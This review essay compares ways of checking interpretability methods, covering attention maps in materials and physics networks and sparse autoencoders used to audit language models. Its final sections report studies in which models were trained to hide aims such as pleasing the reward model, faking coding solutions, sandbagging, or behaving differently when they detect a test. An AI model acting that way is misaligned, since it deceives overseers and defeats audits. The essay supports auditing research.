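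The temperature term restricts the attention map less than it seems to. The scores are dot products of queries and keys, so doubling every query has the same effect as halving τ, and training can scale the queries this way. Only the smoothness term acts directly on the attention weights.

On the artificial spectra, the final errors with and without the penalties were almost identical. In a search over penalty strengths, the error was lowest at intermediate settings, while very strong smoothing spread attention beyond the peak and increased the error. When the penalised network predicted the position of {200}, attention and SHAP both highlighted that peak. This is a useful positive control, and it suggests that the penalties changed what the network uses as well as how its attention map looks. Unlike drug models trained on known contacts, SPEAR was trained without labels showing which peak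 to highlight.

### The {220} peak and thermal conductivity

The team then trained the network to predict thermal conductivity across a film of rare-earth zirconate, a candidate for heat-resistant coatings in turbines. The film contains gadolinium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium in proportions that vary from place to place. The penalised network emphasised the {220} peak, which led the team to re-examine their synchrotron data. In their earlier analysis, they had missed how the position and shape of this peak vary across the film.

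Pearl, Holliman and colleagues (2026) describe that analysis in *Synthesis and Characterization of Compositionally Complex (Gd/Ho/Er/Dy)2Zr2O7 Thin Film Combinatorial Library*. Conductivity was lowest in a region between the gadolinium and dysprosium sources. The unit cell was largest there, and the {200} peak was closest to its position in a cubic crystal. They suggest that the lattice relaxes in this region instead of distorting in one direction.

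Raghavan and colleagues followed this up by fitting the {220} peak at each point and comparing its shape with conductivity. The peak's position correlated most strongly with conductivity, at 0.32, or 0.44 by rank. A straight line through the data would therefore explain about 10 per cent of the variation (0.32 squared). They propose that the peak reflects a tetragonal distortion, in which the unit cell stretches along one axis to accommodate atoms of different sizes.

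The earlier findings predict a correlation in this direction. Larger cells have lower conductivity and shift every peak to a smaller angle, so peak position and conductivity should rise together. Pearl and colleagues also report that the cubic model reproduced most peak positions, with {200} and its relatives as the main exceptions. The position of {220} may therefore mostly measure cell size. The obvious comparison is {111}, which shifts with cell size but does not split under a tetragonal distortion. If its position correlates with conductivity just as well, the network's result does not show anything special about {220}.

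The width and asymmetry of {220} could contain further information, but one of the reasons Raghavan and colleagues give for its importance is doubtful. They point out that peaks at higher angles shift more when the lattice changes, which is true of uniform expansion. But if one axis stretches by a small fraction δ, the {200} spacing splits by δ and the {220} spacing by only δ/2. The higher angle magnifies the {220} split by about 1.4, to roughly 0.7 times the {200} split. A tetragonal distortion should therefore be easier to see in {200}.

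The smoothness penalty could also have favoured {220}. For a single bump of attention, the penalty is proportional to twice the bump's height, so a low, wide bump is penalised less than a tall, narrow one. In these films, strain makes peaks wider at higher angles, which gives {220} a small advantage over {111} and {200}, whatever the conductivity. This can't be the whole explanation, since {311} should be wider still. The penalty also doesn't force attention onto a single peak, because two bumps of half the height incur the same penalty as one.

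More generally, networks using different peaks may predict conductivity equally well, because the peaks vary together. The penalties then help determine which of these networks training produces. SHAP also emphasised a limited set of peaks in the penalised network, so the map may well be faithful to that network. But it would show a peak the network can use to predict conductivity, which may not be the peak most closely tied to heat flow.

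There are also questions about the measurements. Pearl and colleagues measured conductivity at 17 points, used linear regression to estimate it across the film, and then mapped the central 5 × 5 centimetres in detail. Raghavan and colleagues do not specify which map they used. If they used the regression map, most of the values the network learned to predict were estimates. The wafer holder also disturbed the orientation of the crystals in the centre of the film and in three spots about 1.7 centimetres away. SPEAR excluded the central region, but it is unclear whether that region included the three spots. Crystal orientation mainly affects the intensity of a peak, but Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that it could also change the fitted position and shape of the {220} peak if this is actually two unresolved peaks. They recommend X-ray measurements that map the orientation directly.

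### Maps from repeated training runs

The SPEAR paper describes its network's attention as more stable, but the evidence mainly concerns how smooth each attention map is. The paper reports no figures from repeated training runs, so a second network might produce an equally smooth map over a different peak.

Attention heads can differ a good deal between training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers of language models varied most between runs, and that a training setting called weight decay made heads more consistent. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous word appeared at a similar stage of training in different runs, but at different places in the network. Researchers should therefore compare the behaviour they care about across runs, such as the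 total attention on each diffraction peak, rather than match heads by their position in the network.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does a check of this kind for image classifiers. It repeats the analysis on networks trained from different random starting points and reports that its main correlations stay much the same. Ten or twenty such runs should be feasible for the small networks used on spectra. An unstable map is a poor guide to what to measure next, but a stable map can still be wrong, because every run may learn the same confound.

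### A partly linear network for interacting electrons

Another way to make attention easier to interpret is to simplify what happens after it. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (Zhang and von Delft, 2025) does this in a network applied to simulated snapshots of the Hubbard model, a standard description of electrons that hop around a grid and repel each other when they share a site. Each snapshot shows 64 sites, and each site is empty, doubly occupied, or holds one electron with spin up or down. The network had to identify which of nine combinations of temperature and electron density had produced the snapshot.

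Zhang and von Delft replaced the feed-forward networks that normally follow each attention layer with a single one at the end, and removed the normalisation between layers. For two attention layers with weight tables $A_1$ and $A_2$ and value matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the input vectors *X* become

$$X+A_1XW_1+A_2XW_2+A_2A_1XW_1W_2$$

The four terms are the original input, the information moved by each of the two layers alone, and the information that passed through both. The simplified network classified 83 per cent of test snapshots correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The ordinary design did barely better than the simplified one.

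For a given snapshot, this design lets a researcher calculate exactly how much each site contributes to the vectors leaving the attention layers. It does not guarantee the same for the classification, which a feed-forward network computes from those vectors. The attention weights also depend on the snapshot, so changing one site can change them all. Zhang and von Delft's printed maps combine the attention tables but leave out $W_1$ and $W_2$, which can enlarge or shrink a site's contribution.

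They also interpret the attention weights as probabilities in a random process that carries information across the grid. This is mathematically valid because each row of weights adds up to 1, but that is true of any attention table, including one from an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the electrons follow such a process.

In a test with a planted rule, the right half of each snapshot repeated the columns of the left half in a different order. The attention maps mostly connected the matching columns, with some stray highlights. The maps for the Hubbard model were much harder to interpret. Attention was spread widely, which Zhang and von Delft take as a sign that the correlations between electrons may extend over many sites.

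The formula for the attention weights suggests a simpler explanation. For the Hubbard data, the researchers multiplied the weights by a factor that favours nearby sites, a step they left out of the planted test. As published, the formula then applies the softmax function a second time, to numbers that already lie between 0 and 1. No site can then receive more than *e*, or about 2.7, times the weight of another. With 64 sites, the largest possible weight is

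$$\frac{e}{e+63}\approx0.041$$

compared with 0.016 if attention were perfectly even. If the code follows this formula, attention in each layer has to be diffuse whatever the electrons do. Running the planted test with the same two steps would show whether the maps could still reveal a sharp correlation.

Only about one training run in seven produced a top-performing network. Comparing the maps of several such networks would show which patterns are worth pursuing.

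### When a map justifies an experiment

An attention map can be worth following up before it is evidence for a mechanism, because the experiment will provide that evidence. The longer the next step takes, the better the map has to be. Refitting peaks in existing data takes little time, so the {220} map was reason enough to do it. Making new films takes much longer, so a researcher should first check that the highlighted feature doesn't just repeat something already known.

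For {220}, this means fitting the other peaks in the same way and checking whether the shape of {220} improves a prediction that already uses cell size and the {200} offset. The test should hold out whole regions of the film, because neighbouring points are nearly identical. It would also help to know how often a random peak, or the strongest one, would have led to an equally good correlation. If {220} still improves the prediction, researchers could make films with the same cell size but different {220} widths and predict, before measuring them, which should conduct heat better.

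The lead titanate maps support the specific prediction that walls between a- and c-domains affect the resonance frequency more than walls between two c-domains. Researchers could test this on a new film without a network. The Hubbard maps do not yet identify a pattern of sites that an experimenter could look for, so there is reason to improve the analysis before planning a measurement.

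## Auditing language models without a known answer

A company that trains a language model may want to know whether training gave the model an unintended aim, such as scoring well with the program that grades its answers instead of solving the user's problem. Auditors have no reference answer, such as a crystal structure or gene screen, to check their findings against, and the model's own account of itself may be wrong. Many auditors therefore look inside the network with sparse autoencoders, the method that found little regulatory logic in the gene models.

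### How a sparse autoencoder works

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in this vector, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one by one tells a researcher little. A common explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover these directions. In the notation of Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, it approximates an activity vector *x* as

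$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than neurons. If $\hat{x}$ is the approximation, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* most active features.

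Suppose *x* is (1.2, 1.6) and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce *x* exactly with activities of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions, or with an activity of 2 on the third. The activity penalty is proportional to 2.8 for the first two directions and 2 for the third, so training favours the third. But neither the reconstruction nor the penalty depends on what later layers do with *x*. If later layers use the two coordinates separately, the third direction describes *x* compactly, but the network never uses it.

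The features also start out unlabelled. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of labelling them. Researchers show a second language model some texts in which a feature is strongly active and some in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They then check how well the label predicts the feature's activity in new text. Accurate prediction shows that the label fits the feature, but the network may still use the feature for something else.

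### Protein features scored against a database

With proteins, researchers can check the labels independently. Simon and Zou trained autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, expanding each layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites, domains and other parts of proteins. They counted a feature as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

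Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 kinds of annotation, and the neurons covered 15. Part of this difference arises because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. At most 25 per cent of features matched an annotation, compared with 14 per cent of neurons. The scoring was also generous, since a feature received full credit for finding a domain if it was active on even one residue there. One feature that marks two positions in a domain of several hundred residues has a recall of 0.011 by the ordinary count and 1.0 by this one.

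As a null model, Simon and Zou shuffled the parameters of ESM-2 and repeated the analysis. No feature matched any of the biological concepts, so the matches in the original model reflect its training. Hundreds of features still responded to a single kind of amino acid, but even an untrained network can pass that information on from its input.

A feature can seem wrong because the reference database is missing a label. One feature is active at a fixed position in a pattern called the Nudix box. It was also active in a protein that Swiss-Prot does not label as having this pattern, but a second database, InterPro, lists the pattern for that protein.

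However, Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20 per cent of the features. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe a sample of 1,200 features, and predictions from these descriptions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the features' real activity in new proteins. Auditors of a general language model have to rely almost entirely on such descriptions because no database lists the concepts the model should contain. A label is therefore often only a plausible reading of a few examples.

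### Features from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-network test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders to find out how much a good label score proves. The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model size, they trained autoencoders on the ordinary network and on three random versions. One version had the parameters from before training. The other two had new random parameters of the same typical magnitude as the trained ones, and one of these kept the learned word vectors. As a control, the researchers fed the trained network new random numbers for every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

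Researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a version of Llama 3.1 label them. Llama then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones where the feature was active. At the largest model size, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. At the smallest size, the random networks scored lower than the trained one.

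Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained network but stayed low in the random networks, because many of their features responded to a single word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks". By contrast, one feature from a middle layer of the trained network responded to a range of expressions about economic development.

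Defenders of the method made the same point in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They argued that features that respond to one word are the easiest to label, so random networks can earn high scores without containing anything complicated. They also cited Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders, from 2023, which included a one-layer network with random parameters. The researchers found many single-word features in that network but could not make sense of most of the others.

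This defence is convincing about the features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. But accepting it means accepting that a high average label score is poor evidence. A reference answer helps a lot, as the protein results show. The shuffled ESM-2 also produced easily labelled features, and only the comparison with more complex annotations distinguished it from the trained network. An auditor without such a reference could at least test whether a label predicts a feature's activity better than the single best word does.

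### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all directions were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation but found almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the directions, so the task was solvable.

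In a more realistic version, some directions were much rarer than others. All four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The directions they missed were the rare ones. A hidden aim may affect only a small fraction of a model's answers, so an audit that finds no feature for it is weak evidence that the aim is absent.

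The researchers then trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with three baselines. The first kept the features' directions fixed at random values. The second let each direction move only while its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, except for its thresholds.

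The main result is that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. They score 0.87 against 0.90 for predicting a feature's activity from its label, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a given concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An edit might, for example, change the country the model gives for Paris but not the language. On two of the measures, however, the closest match comes from the baseline whose directions could move.

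| Measure | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Fact editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

A "nearly fixed" direction can still change a lot. If its cosine with its starting point is 0.8, it can have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training could bring a random direction much closer to a useful one. In both baselines with restricted directions, the encoder could also learn freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what the labels describe. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had a label accuracy above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

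The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above that baseline, while autoencoders with fully fixed parts score 0.07 to 0.13 above it.

The experiments therefore show that the usual measures are insensitive, but not that training an autoencoder achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their baselines would be useful for InterPLM, which randomised the protein model but not the autoencoder. Fitting a partly random autoencoder to the trained ESM-2 and scoring it against Swiss-Prot would show how many of the 2,548 matches depend on learned features.

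### Concepts nobody specified in advance

Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders differently, arguing that most of the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept to look for. In one study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the network's activity directly. In another, prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the activity of the matching feature. Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are more useful when the researcher does not know what to look for, because they produce a list of candidate concepts. For example, autoencoders have helped researchers find which topics in a headline predict clicks.

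A feature can suggest a useful candidate to an auditor searching for a hidden aim, even if it describes the model's computation poorly, provided the auditor then tests the candidate in some other way. This defence of using such features is weaker when the auditor wants to rule an aim out, because the list of candidates can be incomplete.

It also helps if the feature stays active when the text is paraphrased, which an auditor can check without a reference answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features active on a text remained active on a paraphrase. In autoencoders for GPT-2, the rate for common features was at least 0.956. For rare features, it fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the autoencoder grew and more features could be active at once. A further experiment separated these two changes. Raising the number of active features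 from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the size of the autoencoder made little difference.

Having more active features improved the reconstruction, so the usual measure of quality moved in the wrong direction. "Rare" here means active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens. The averages leave out rarer features, which may be the ones an auditor most needs. Some features may also disappear for a good reason, because the paraphrase removed the particular wording they respond to.

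### Searching for a planted aim

Auditors can get a known answer by planting one, as chemists did with invented binding rules. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to give answers that the model predicted would get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the successful teams inspected active autoencoder features but also had other techniques. The experiment shows that a search with such tools can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much the autoencoders added.

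Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made that comparison on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it, and then used a milder or a stronger form of training to stop the model from admitting it. The combinations produced 56 models.

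A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
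| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the network's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. A helper model wrote many different prompts for them and returned all the results, and without this help the same tools did no better than chat. Ten guesses per run are generous, since an auditor who listed common faults without investigating would probably include flattery. Scoring lists written by an auditor with no access to the target would show how much of the 35.5 per cent comes from guessing.

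Tools that read or changed the network's activity helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against admissions. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while the best outside tool reached 86.6. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped in individual cases. On one model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, chat with an autoencoder in 8, and two of the outside tools in 15.

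Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. In the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool should be shown to work in a full audit as well as in isolation.

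The comparison may underrate the autoencoder and overrate the best outside tool. The autoencoder was applied only to the model's activity on 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that depends on context. The best outside tool gives the model raw text to continue, and its gains were largest for models trained on documents. It may work partly by getting the model to reproduce the documents that planted the behaviour. An aim that arose in ordinary training would leave no such documents to reproduce. On models trained on conversations and with the stronger protection, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

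### When questioning is enough

A tool that examines a model's internals can seem useful only because the auditor asked the model too few questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to distinguish this from real usefulness. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about one to four of ten facts in the prompt. For example, a model might say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to explain the true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to explain a false rule based on other facts.

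The auditor saw ten questions with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other answers. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal auditor:

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the best possible accuracy, *D* is the set of questions and answers, *V* is the model's explanation, and *W* is the tool's output. *I* measures how much information *W* adds to *D* and *V* about the answer *Y* to a new question *X*. If *I* is zero, the tool cannot improve accuracy. If *I* is 0.005, the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.005/2} = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points.

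When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examines the model's internals. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and two other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. The likely reason, which resembles a problem with attention maps, is that the autoencoder's output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, whereas the gradients reflected which facts changed the answer. A feature's label, such as "low oversight", can be correct for every prompt that mentions low oversight, even when the model ignores that fact.

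*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for models with planted biases about patients. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often questioning uncovered it (correlation 0.79). All three tested tools that use a model's internals helped uncover racial bias, but one of them, steering the network's activity, reduced the recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Tools that examine a model's internals can therefore help when its statements are misleading, but the measured gains are small and come more from measuring influence on the output than from labelling features.

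### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking its predictions, which does not require a planted answer. For *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and had a language model investigate them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use "max" as the upper limit. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers. This change showed that the names had misled Gemma, so nobody needed to know the cause beforehand. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

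The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that had helped in planted audits, namely sparse autoencoders and two methods that describe a network's activity in sentences. A strong language model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This result held across two target models and three families of predictor.

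The tools usually identified both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely linked them as cause and effect. One of the sentence-writing methods produced an explicit causal statement in only 0.6 per cent of the cases with a real effect. The predictor had to infer causes from concepts that appeared near each other, as readers of attention maps do.

This is good evidence about explaining behaviour that an auditor has already seen. It is weaker evidence about finding a hidden aim, because the conversation already contains the behaviour and often includes clues to its cause. The researchers also excluded tools that change the network's activity, since such a tool could come close to running the experiment itself, but an auditor has no reason to accept that restriction.

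### Which tests need a known answer

| Test | What it needs | Possible without a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a map or feature against a reference | Independent facts, such as a crystal structure or Swiss-Prot | No |
| Choosing heads or features by labels | A few cases with known answers | No |
| Planting a rule or aim | A model built for the purpose | Only as a test of the tools |
| Null model | A version without the learned content | Yes |
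| Simple baseline | A cheaper source of the same information, such as the conversation alone | Yes |
| Ablation and patching | Access to the network's activity | Yes |
| Predicting new behaviour | Permission to run the model on new prompts | Yes |
| Checking stability | Paraphrases or repeated training runs | Yes |

Null models and simple baselines can be used without a known answer only if the scores they compare don't depend on one. The variance baseline that undermined Geneformer's attention, for example, needed a knockdown screen as a reference. Heap and colleagues needed no reference because they scored labels by how well the labels predicted a feature's activity, which anyone can measure. An auditor therefore has to compute the score from the model's own activity or behaviour.

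Suppose an autoencoder finds a feature in a coding model, and a second model labels it "pleasing the grader". The auditor can first check whether a search for words like "test" and "score" picks out the same passages. If it does, the label may describe the text rather than an aim. Next, the auditor can switch the feature off and see whether the model's code changes differently than when other, equally active features in the same layer are switched off. Finally, the auditor can tell the model in the prompt that nobody will grade the code. If the label is right, the model should stop tailoring its code to the tests. If that happens on new tasks, and an auditor who had read only the conversations did not predict it, the feature has helped predict the model's behavior. A failed prediction would count against the label but would not rule out other aims.

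### Where the comparison with science breaks down

A scientist who doubts an attention map can test the claim against nature, and the result counts even if the map misrepresented the network. An auditor is asking about the network itself, so there is nothing separate to test. RXNMapper was useful without proof that the network relied on the chosen head, but an unfaithful explanation of a model's aims has no comparable use.

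Auditors can run and repeat experiments more easily than most scientists can, but those experiments cover only the situations that someone thinks of trying. For example, one of the planted behaviours in AuditBench, hiding messages about AI welfare in the output, appears only when the prompt suggests that the model is producing training data. Unlike a protein, which folds the same way whatever shape a crystallographer is looking for, a model may also answer differently if it recognises a test.

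A planted aim may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises during training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant an aim changes a small, easily readable part of a network's activity, which would make planted aims easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared several ways of planting a behaviour and found that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on the training method.

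Planting a behaviour may instead make it harder to find with sparse autoencoders. AuditBench and *Pando* both used autoencoders for Llama and Gemma that other groups had released before anyone planted these behaviours. Such an autoencoder could not have learned a feature for the new behaviour, so it can show the behaviour only through older features. An aim that arose in ordinary training would already be present in the activity from which the autoencoder learns.

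Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This argument is reasonable for gradients, which need no separate training, but less so for an autoencoder trained on a different version of the model. Retraining the autoencoder on each model with a planted rule and repeating the audit would show how much this mismatch matters.
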